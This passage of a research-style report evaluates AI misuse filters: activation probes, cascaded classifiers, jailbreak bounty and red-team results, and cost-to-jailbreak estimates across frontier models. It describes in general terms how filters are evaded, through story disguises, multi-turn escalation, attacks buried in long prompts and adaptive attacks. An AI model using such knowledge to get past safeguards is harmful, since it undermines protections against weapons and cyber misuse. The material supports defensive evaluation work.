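BCE is the same penalty as in the 2025 classifiers. The constant *τ* controls how strongly the weights favor high scores, and Anthropic set it to 1. At that setting, a token with an average score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4.

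In a harmful text, a harmless opening hardly affects the loss as long as the probe gives a high score later. The probe can't avoid the penalty by scoring the whole text low, because the weights always add up to 1. In a harmless text, the loss heavily penalizes a confident false alarm, because the token with the highest score gets the largest weight. This suits a filter that stops an answer at the first high score. Anthropic also trained probes with its 2025 method, but the new loss gave better results.

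#### How accurate a probe is

Anthropic tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. When Anthropic set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the separate language model previously used as the first stage of the cascade, and almost as well as the one used as the second. However, it flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

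The 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues had found something similar for requests about biological weapons. A probe with a running average performed about as well as a separate classifier that used between 2% and 9% of the guarded model's compute. A simpler probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long text.

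*When Do Model Internals Help?* found that classifiers that read the text were generally more accurate than probes on complete answers. The strongest argument for a probe is that it adds almost no computation, and developers can add a text classifier where they need more accuracy.

### The production system

Anthropic's final design does this. A probe reads every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

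final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining a probe with a text classifier works better than using either alone. Anthropic compared how different classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts and found that the probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. Since the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes, each can correct some of the other's.

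*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) provides independent support for pairing a probe with a separate classifier. It tested a probe that detects prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the material that a model processes. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless texts, the probe caught all the plain attacks but only 48% when the attack was designed with full knowledge of the model's internals. The detection rate of a separate text classifier, which the attack had not targeted, fell only from 62.5% to 60%.

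The same result weakens Anthropic's claim that probes are harder to fool because attackers can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. An attacker with the weights could manipulate them. Customers of Anthropic's hosted service don't have the weights, so the claim may hold better there, as long as nobody steals them.

The first stage uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives a total of about 0.055 on the earlier scale, an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43. Anthropic reports the same eightfold saving. Users rarely wait for the second check because most exchanges never reach it. Of those that do, fewer than 1 in 100 are refused. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, Anthropic now uses the same structure in the cyber safeguards for Claude Opus 5.

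*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems, with the computing cost of the older design set at 100%:

| System | Relative computing cost | Production requests refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
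| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute used by the older filter, while the "about 1%" in Anthropic's summary is a share of the compute used to run the guarded model. The two figures roughly agree, since the older filter used 23.7% as much compute as the guarded model, and 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

### Two refusal rates for the older design

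In its summary, Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*. The table gives 0.073% for what looks like the same system, from which the drop is only about 32%.

The two figures come from different systems and were measured differently. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, measured on a small sample. For the 2026 paper, Anthropic rebuilt the older design with a different output classifier and new thresholds, then measured the share of requests this version refused during its first week in service. The lower figure is the fairer baseline for judging the new architecture, because the other systems in the table had similar thresholds.

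On that basis, the production system refuses more than the two systems before it, 0.050% compared with 0.038% and 0.036%. But the rates come from different periods. Anthropic measured the production system from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, in a "shadow" test, in which the filter scores real traffic without blocking anything. Its rate also includes flagged requests that were harmful, although Anthropic's summary presents it as a rate for harmless requests. All four rates are low, and the differences between them are too small and too dependent on the traffic to show much about which design is most convenient for users.

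### Is the new system harder to break?

Anthropic says the production system is the most robust it has tested. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, found one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours of work, and found no method that worked on all eight questions. It had 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the lowest rate of the four, compared with 0.019 for the older design, which had the highest.

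But a rate based on one event is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, and the older design's rate falls well inside it. If the new system were as weak as the old one, testers would have found three or four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

The evidence that reading whole exchanges helps is somewhat better. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems combined, less than half the older design's rate. If all four systems were equally strong, a gap at least this large in favor of the newer ones would occur by chance about one time in twenty. But this calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and testers build on what worked before.

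Anthropic also changed the test between rounds. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions along with the grading criteria. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for methods that worked on every question and less for narrower ones, and stopped deducting attempts from participants' credits. Some of these changes probably made testers more effective, while the lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged reports that would have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic counted attempts only from participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused, assuming the others were using the access for something else, so the number of attempts depends partly on the filter.

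Bounty participants are also not the strongest attackers. None of them found a method that got past the two-stage cascade and produced answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. Expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A later Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applied a strong automated attack to 25 harmful biology questions. Between 92% and 100% of the resulting exchanges got past Anthropic's latest deployed exchange classifier, depending on which Claude model had answered. The cost savings are therefore much better established than the ranking by robustness, because they are calculated from operation counts and the share of traffic passed on, which don't depend on the skill or luck of a few hundred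 testers.

### How much a jailbreak worsens the answer

Getting past a filter doesn't guarantee a useful answer. A model that has to follow complicated instructions while solving a hard problem may solve it less well. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines this loss as the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears under a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

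Anthropic measured how two bypasses affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its score fell to 49% under one bypass and 32.3% under the other, relative drops of 34% and 56%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Anthropic took the wide gap between the two bypasses as a warning that attackers could probably find others that reduced accuracy less.

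Caution was warranted, because a capable model can keep most of its accuracy under jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models on five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of phrasing the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost only 7.7%. Opus 4.6 with jailbreaks still did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 without them.

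Stronger models seem to lose less performance mainly because they can follow elaborate instructions and still have capacity left for the question. Weaker models often failed to decode the disguised question. Losses were also larger on tasks that require reasoning: across all models, GPQA Diamond scores fell by 21.8%, compared with 12% on a biology test that depends mostly on recall. The strong automated attack against the exchange classifier reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%, apparently because it left the question unchanged.

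Multiple-choice tests may understate how much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment with multi-step tasks, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even for a version of Opus 4.6. Still, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to make answers worse when arguing that a model is safe to release. The same concern weakens Anthropic's 2025 illustration of a 50-step weapons project, in which nearly all the protection came from attackers getting only partial answers to some of their questions.

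### Classifiers that run on ordinary processors

A company that can't read a model's activations can use the small text classifiers described earlier, which are also cheap and don't need the graphics chips that language models run on. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* compared several of these classifiers with neural networks.

The study combined nine public collections of prompts, which contained 43,523 different texts after the removal of duplicates. In the first test, the classifiers trained and were tested on a mixture of all nine. In the second, they trained on four collections and faced prompts from the other five. The third altered the spelling and characters of familiar prompts. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught):

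F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Classifier | Cost per million requests | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts | Altered spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear word-count classifier | $0.17 | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | $2.77 | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 |
| Small neural network (Mamba-130M) | $6.80 | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 |
| Small language model (Gemma-2-2B) | $13.54 | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 |

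The low-compute classifiers come within about one point of the language model on familiar prompts and do much better than it on prompts with altered spelling. They fail badly on unfamiliar prompts, where the linear classifier caught only 27% of the attacks, presumably because it had learned the vocabulary of its training examples and the new prompts used different words.

Because 97% of the unfamiliar prompts were malicious, a program that flagged everything would score 0.985, higher than the small neural network's 0.981. The published accuracy and recall imply that the network wrongly flagged about 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test. That error rate would make it unusable on real traffic, where almost everything is harmless.

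The study's light two-stage cascade, mentioned earlier, did badly on unfamiliar prompts because it used the neural network only when the lightweight first-stage classifier gave an uncertain score. That classifier confidently labeled 72% of unfamiliar attacks harmless, so the network never received them. Passing on prompts with a wider range of scores helped, but adjusting the threshold can't catch an attack that the first stage rates as clearly harmless.

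A probe has a better chance with unfamiliar wording because it uses a large model's processing of the text rather than a list of known words. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers on datasets they had not been trained on. A probe that read activations directly scored 0.912, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The processor study used different prompts and a different measure, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Unfamiliar data is also an easier test than a deliberate attack, since nobody chose those prompts to defeat the classifier.

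## How much effort does it take to get past the filters?

Most of the red-teaming results so far come from Anthropic's tests of its own filters. Outside testers have also measured how much work it takes to break a model's safeguards. Their most detailed results concern biological and chemical weapons, for which developers have built some of their strongest filters.

### How testers measure effort

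The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful questions that an attack gets the model to answer. Testers also look for universal jailbreaks, but they define these differently, so their counts can't be compared directly. Anthropic's bounty programs required success on every question. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, accepts a method that works on three-quarters of the questions in one field. The UK AI Security Institute looks for methods that reliably produce answers almost as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards.

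Testers then report how much work or money it took to find the method. Hours of expert work are easy to understand, but they depend on the expert and the tools they already have. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red-teaming, calls time "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). FAR.AI's dollar figures cover the price of sending requests to the model but not the work of building the attack tools. Both measures apply to whoever finds a method first, and anyone who copies it later needs much less time or money.

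### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's red team found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published the report in December 2025.

The report's best-known figure comes from tests of two leading models, which the institute doesn't name, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes on the first model, because an existing public attack worked. It took more than seven hours on the second, because the expert had to develop a new attack. The two attacks performed about equally well, and the institute describes the difference in time as roughly 40-fold.

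The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), presents this as an improvement "between model generations". That could suggest a rate of progress for the whole industry, which two tests can't establish. The institute doesn't say that the same company made both models. Davies says his team broke some developers' latest models in about 30 minutes, while others took about five hours. Part of the 40-fold difference could therefore come from how careful each company was, rather than from progress over time.

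The 10-minute figure also covers only the time it took to apply a known attack that the developer hadn't blocked, not the time needed to discover one. Forcing an expert to invent a new attack is still progress, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to do so.

The UK AI Security Institute credits the improvement to extra safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster fixes for the jailbreaks that testers find. More capable models aren't automatically harder to break. The institute ran a public attack competition with Gray Swan, an AI security company, and models' scores on the GPQA science test explained less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a disguised request that its weaker filter can't.

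Protection can vary widely within one model because it depends on where the company focuses its effort. Davies reports that getting past one model's filters took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. This 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the one between the two models released six months apart. Some filters cover only one kind of request, and the institute adds that fields with few harmless uses may be easier to defend. Coverage also has gaps within a field, where models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

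### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which names the models tested, Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same attacks on four companies' flagship models in June and July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. The software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

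The full test had 360 harmful questions, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that had little legitimate use and that outside experts had reviewed. The other half stated a harmful aim openly.

Running every attack on every question would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight questions per field. Attacks that succeeded on at least half of these advanced to 24 other questions, and those that succeeded on at least half of those 24 advanced to all 72. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the questions in one or more fields. Three automatic graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the requested harmful detail.

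| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Estimated cost of the first one in a field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, none found in biology |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

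More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. The expert's attacks did best in the same fields as random attacks, so the expert mostly found more weaknesses in the same areas.

The average cost is what FAR.AI spent on requests divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, which implies a budget of about $3,700 for the random search on Grok and $5,000 for the one on Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the lowest average for any field as $24, for cyber requests to Grok. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to check that it works reliably. The last column gives the estimated cost of finding and checking one, assuming that the attacker screens each candidate on a few questions before testing it fully. By this estimate, a jailbreak for Gemini costs slightly more than the "under $300" in FAR.AI's headline.

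FAR.AI also describes the gap between the strongest and weakest models as more than a hundredfold, but its size depends on the screening step. If the attacker tests every candidate in full, the median cost across the five fields rises to $925 for Grok and $3,300 for Gemini, while the lower limit for the other two models stays at $14,200. That is at least 15 times the cost for Grok and four times the cost for Gemini. Timm and colleagues found the same order of models under every assumption they tried. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), a separate ranking by the security vendor F5, also puts Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last.

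### What it means that two models held

If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so hundreds of thousands could still work even after such a result. The $14,200 figure comes from the same reasoning and is a lower limit on what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools should expect to pay. Nobody has shown that this amount, or any other, would be enough.

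FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Automated attacks have succeeded against leading filters, including Anthropic's.

Cisco, a network equipment company, compared single requests with conversations in which the attacker kept adjusting after a refusal, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The 15 models were older than those FAR.AI tested, and the tests covered general harms. In the longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, from a few percent to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, and from a few percent to between 11% and 16% for Claude models. A model that resists prepared attacks may do much worse against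 someone who responds to its answers, although Amazon's three models resisted attacks better in long conversations than in single requests.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two that failed in other fields, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every field. All four companies could be guarding biology especially well, which would fit the institute's findings. But the zeros for biology are weaker evidence than they look, because the automatic graders may have missed some successes. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology question would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread quite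 that evenly, since FAR.AI counted ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

The graders also didn't check whether the answers were correct. This probably matters less for the newest models, because Zhu and colleagues found that they lose little accuracy under many jailbreaks.

There is less evidence for models released since September 2026. SecureBio's result for GPT-6 Astra is a refusal rate, which doesn't show how long a determined attacker would need to get past the filters. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers models including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, but gives no figure for the decline. This finding agrees with Cisco's results for most of the older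 models, but it doesn't show whether the newest filters take more hours to break than those of 2025.

### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

Whether these results show that filters fail depends mostly on the attacker. Skilled testers keep breaking filters, but a filter may still be good enough if breaking it takes more skill or patience than most attackers have, and if the delay gives the developer time to notice the attack.

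The first reading seems correct for a government weapons program or a well-funded group. Seven hours is one working day for a specialist, and $14,200 is a small expense. RAND (2026), a research organization that has proposed nine layers of defense against AI-enabled biological attacks, considers such groups harder to stop but suggests that higher costs or a greater chance of being caught may discourage them. However, a filter that takes a day to defeat adds little to the cost of a weapons program.

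The second reading fits a lone person with little money or training. RAND thinks defenders may be able to stop such a person by cutting off materials and information. If an expert needs seven hours to get past the filters, this person may need weeks or may never succeed. This person would also lack the graders that testers used to check whether an answer was good enough.

Searching for a way past the filters can also expose an attacker, because the filters force many attempts and each one is another chance of detection. In the first stage alone, FAR.AI sent about 60,000 harmful requests to each model. A developer that monitors accounts should notice anyone who does something similar, and could close the account before the search succeeds. Splitting the search across several accounts or companies would make it harder to spot. RAND therefore wants companies and governments to share warning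 signs, so that they can recognize a pattern that looks harmless in any one place.

The effort described above is needed only when an attacker has to find a jailbreak independently. Once a skilled person publishes one, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. The institute's 10-minute test is an example. A filter that takes an expert seven hours to break will keep out amateurs only if experts keep their methods private or the developer responds quickly.

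An attacker who can't get a chemical weapons question past Claude Fable 5's filters can switch to another model, such as Grok 4.5, for which FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for chemistry costs $102. If both models can answer the question well enough, the stronger filter adds almost no protection. Strong filters matter most for questions that only the best-defended models can answer.

The Frontier Model Forum's draft system for rating cyber jailbreaks scores each one from zero to three on four counts, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The capability gain matters most, and it is zero if the attacker could do just as well with other available tools. The same test would be useful for biology and chemistry, where hours and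 dollars measure how hard a model is to break but not how much capability the attacker gains.

The UK AI Security Institute makes a more modest case for filters. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so an ability that only a few guarded models have today will eventually appear in models without good safeguards. Strong filters on the leading models can delay when malicious users get cheap access to it. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and others can prepare. Its report put open-weight models, which users can run without a filter, four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap still holds, the buffer probably lasts only months. That may be long enough to repair a known software flaw, but it is very little time to build up vaccine production or disease surveillance.

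### What patching has achieved

The argument for delay also depends on developers fixing what testers find, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) writes that the UK institute, which he directs, found dozens of vulnerabilities in biological safeguards, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, while working with OpenAI and Anthropic. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that tests by the institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, led Anthropic to change the architecture of its classifiers and improve specific filters.

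OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day after the US center reported them. The flaws let an attacker take over a user's session under certain conditions. They were not gaps in a filter, so the repair time doesn't show how long it takes to close one.

Repeated testing seems to have strengthened both companies' safeguards. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models whose safeguards held in its main comparison. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of these safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defense, during which testers kept attacking them and the companies kept repairing them.

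A patch may stop only one version of an attack, though. FAR.AI rewrote the published jailbreaks it used because it expected that companies had blocked exact copies, and many of the rewritten versions worked on Grok and Gemini. Progress can also be limited to one field. The ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 were gone in Grok 4.5, but the newer model had a similar number or more in each of the other four fields.

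Davies says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress during its two years of testing. He thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that his team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking advice in about six hours.

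## How well do filters work against cyber misuse?

The six-hour result for ChatGPT concerned hacking, which is harder to filter than chemical weapons. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, so a filter that blocks the whole subject turns away few honest users. But programmers look for flaws in code every day, and companies pay security testers to break into their networks, so an attacker's requests can look just like legitimate ones.

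### Why simple filters fail on security requests

Anthropic has published a list of what the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should and should not block. It sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test it, writing exploits | Block for now |
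| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs, studying how malware works | Allow |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Professional testers write exploits to show a client that a flaw is dangerous, and criminals write them to break into systems. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authority. A user can claim to have permission, but the classifier can't check the claim from the text. Anthropic therefore plans to block the high-risk category until it has better ways of limiting access to people it trusts.

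A word list would work especially badly as a filter for cyber misuse, because security engineers often use words such as "exploit" and "malware", while an attacker can paste in some code and ask only what is wrong with it. Even a filter that understood the text perfectly may not be able to tell what to block. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but to let it find the rest, because defenders benefit from knowing what to repair. Whether a flaw should be blocked therefore depends on what other companies' models can find, which changes with every release.

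Anthropic deals with the uncertainty by setting its classifier to pass only requests that look clearly safe. This also blocks harmless and low-risk requests that Anthropic would rather allow, which it calls the "safety margin". The margin is larger for Fable 5 than for Anthropic's earlier models.

Cyber attacks also take many steps. An agent might read some source code, run a program, notice a crash and write a short script, and each of these steps could equally be part of ordinary debugging. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes a Microsoft finding that a series of harmless-looking questions in a chat could get past safety filters in fewer than 10 exchanges. OpenAI responded to the problem in GPT-5.5, its flagship model before GPT-5.6 Sol, by restricting certain combinations of steps. Users without verified access can't have the model search for flaws on a large scale or chain several flaws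 into one attack.

A filter has to read the whole conversation to recognize such a combination. In programming work, that conversation may include hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

### Google's test of probes on cyber requests

Google studied these difficulties while developing filters for Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, it trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyber attacks. The probes read only the user's input, not the model's answers.

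Google tested them on nine collections of prompts. Four were harmless:

- short, ordinary coding requests from real users, with personal information removed;
- short security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous past breach;
- invented conversations about security that never turn malicious;
- ordinary coding requests placed among so much code that the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

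The other five collections contained attacks. Security experts collected short, plain requests for help with an attack. Google also hid attack requests in very long code, generated conversations that began innocently and became malicious, and applied publicly known jailbreaks to the plain requests. For the last, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each plain request as part of a story, and an automatic grader checked that the story still led the model to give a harmful answer.

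The probes were trained on material similar to five of these collections, but not on the very long prompts, the known jailbreaks or the stories, so those collections test whether a probe works on unfamiliar kinds of input.

#### What each kind of error costs

Google combined the error rates into one number by giving each a weight:

weighted error = (the sum of *w<sub>i</sub>* × *e<sub>i</sub>*) / (the sum of *w<sub>i</sub>*)

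Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is the error rate on collection *i*. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a harmless security question. Flagging one more percent of ordinary requests therefore counts as much as missing ten more percent of attacks. The weight of 50 makes sense because nearly all traffic is ordinary. The weight of 2 means that Google is more tolerant of wrongly flagging harmless questions from people who work in security.

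Google set each probe's threshold by minimizing this error on a separate set of prompts that included only ordinary requests and plain attacks. The weight of 2 therefore affected Google's ranking of the finished probes but not their thresholds.

#### The results

The table compares the probe that Google selected for further experiments with two language models that received written instructions and judged each prompt.

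| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Short security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Very long ordinary requests | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Plain short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
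| Conversations that turn malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models and matches or beats Flash on three of the five kinds of attack. It does much worse on the other two, conversations that turn malicious and stories, where the harmful purpose is spread through the text. It also flags fewer harmless security questions than Flash. However, the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 149 questions, which would mean the probe flagged 10 and Flash flagged 21.

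Flash has the lowest overall error, with a published figure of 2.04% compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. Both figures seem to use a weight of 2 for missed attacks rather than the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the error rates in the table give about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the probe, a somewhat wider gap.

At a false positive rate of 0.7%, the probe would flag about 7,000 of every million ordinary coding requests. A developer could use it to choose which requests to review further, but not as the only basis for blocking users.

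#### Finding one bad request in a million tokens

The simpler probes missed most attacks hidden in very long prompts. A linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of them, because a 90-token attack barely changes the average of a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88%, because the small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens add up.

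Taking only the highest score fixes this but causes false alarms, because a longer text is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores high by chance. One probe of this kind caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

The selected probe combines the two approaches. It takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages:

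*a<sub>t</sub>* = (the sum of *α<sub>j</sub>* × *v<sub>j</sub>*) / (the sum of *α<sub>j</sub>*), over the ten tokens ending at *t*

score = the highest *a<sub>t</sub>* in the prompt

Here *v<sub>j</sub>* measures how much token *j* looks like part of an attack, and *α<sub>j</sub>* is the weight the probe has learned to give it. The average covers only ten tokens, so surrounding code can't dilute a suspicious passage, and averaging gives a single odd token less influence than it would have alone. This design missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

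When Google trained the attention probe on long prompts instead, it worked about as well, missing 1.3% of attacks. But training was 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory.

The probe's design affected its error much more than the random starting point of its training did. Google trained each design 100 times from different starting points. Choosing the best run lowered the overall error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while switching from the simple linear probe to the best design lowered it by about four points. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically writes and tests programs, found another design that performed about as well as the selected probe.

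#### Asking a language model about doubtful cases

Google then paired the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The system passes requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Flash to judge. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the pair made fewer errors by the weighted measure than either did alone. Google also reports a cascade that beat Flash while using about one-fiftieth of its computing. The error bars overlap for most of these comparisons, so the evidence is stronger for the saving in computing than for better accuracy.

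Sending Flash more than the best share of requests increased the error, which is plausible because the probe is better than Flash at some tasks. In Google's cascade, the probe alone classifies the requests with the highest and lowest scores, whereas in Anthropic's, the larger classifier checks everything that the probe flags.

Google has since deployed misuse probes in versions of Gemini that customers use, but it acknowledges that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the filter. A determined attacker might get past the probe more often than the 42.5% miss rate suggests, because each of the stories Google calls "adaptive red teaming" came from a single rewrite. An earlier method, in which the attacking model revised its prompts after feedback, was more complicated and not significantly better. A skilled person who studied the filter and kept trying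 would probably do better than either method. The probe seems most useful against people who ask plainly or copy a known jailbreak.

### What testers found in complete systems

Google tested its input filters on their own. An attacker usually faces refusal training, output filters and account monitoring as well, so the most useful tests cover all these safeguards together.

The UK AI Security Institute ran such a test on GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop, about as long as the institute had needed to develop one for biological questions on the better-protected of the two models in its 2025 comparison.

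OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The institute couldn't verify them because the version it received for the retest had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its separate campaigns with outside testers. That shows that OpenAI closed the gaps these testers had found, but not how long the institute's experts would have needed to find a new one.

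Refusal training had not improved consistently either. On difficult cyber conversations based on real use, GPT-5.5 followed OpenAI's policy 92.8% of the time, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4. On invented conversations, it scored 97.5%, up from 97.3%. These tests include harmless requests that the model should answer, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model helped attackers more.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5

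FAR.AI's comparison in June and July 2026 included 72 cyber questions, and none of its 1,500 attacks worked as a universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyber attacks. Both findings can be true because FAR.AI did not test attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

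FAR.AI described its test as a low bar. It published a minimum standard with the results, listing attacks that every frontier model should withstand. The announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), warns that meeting the standard does not make a model secure. Fable 5's result may also be partly due to its large safety margin, because a filter that blocks many borderline requests leaves an attacker fewer ways to phrase a harmful one.

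#### GPT-6 Astra and later models

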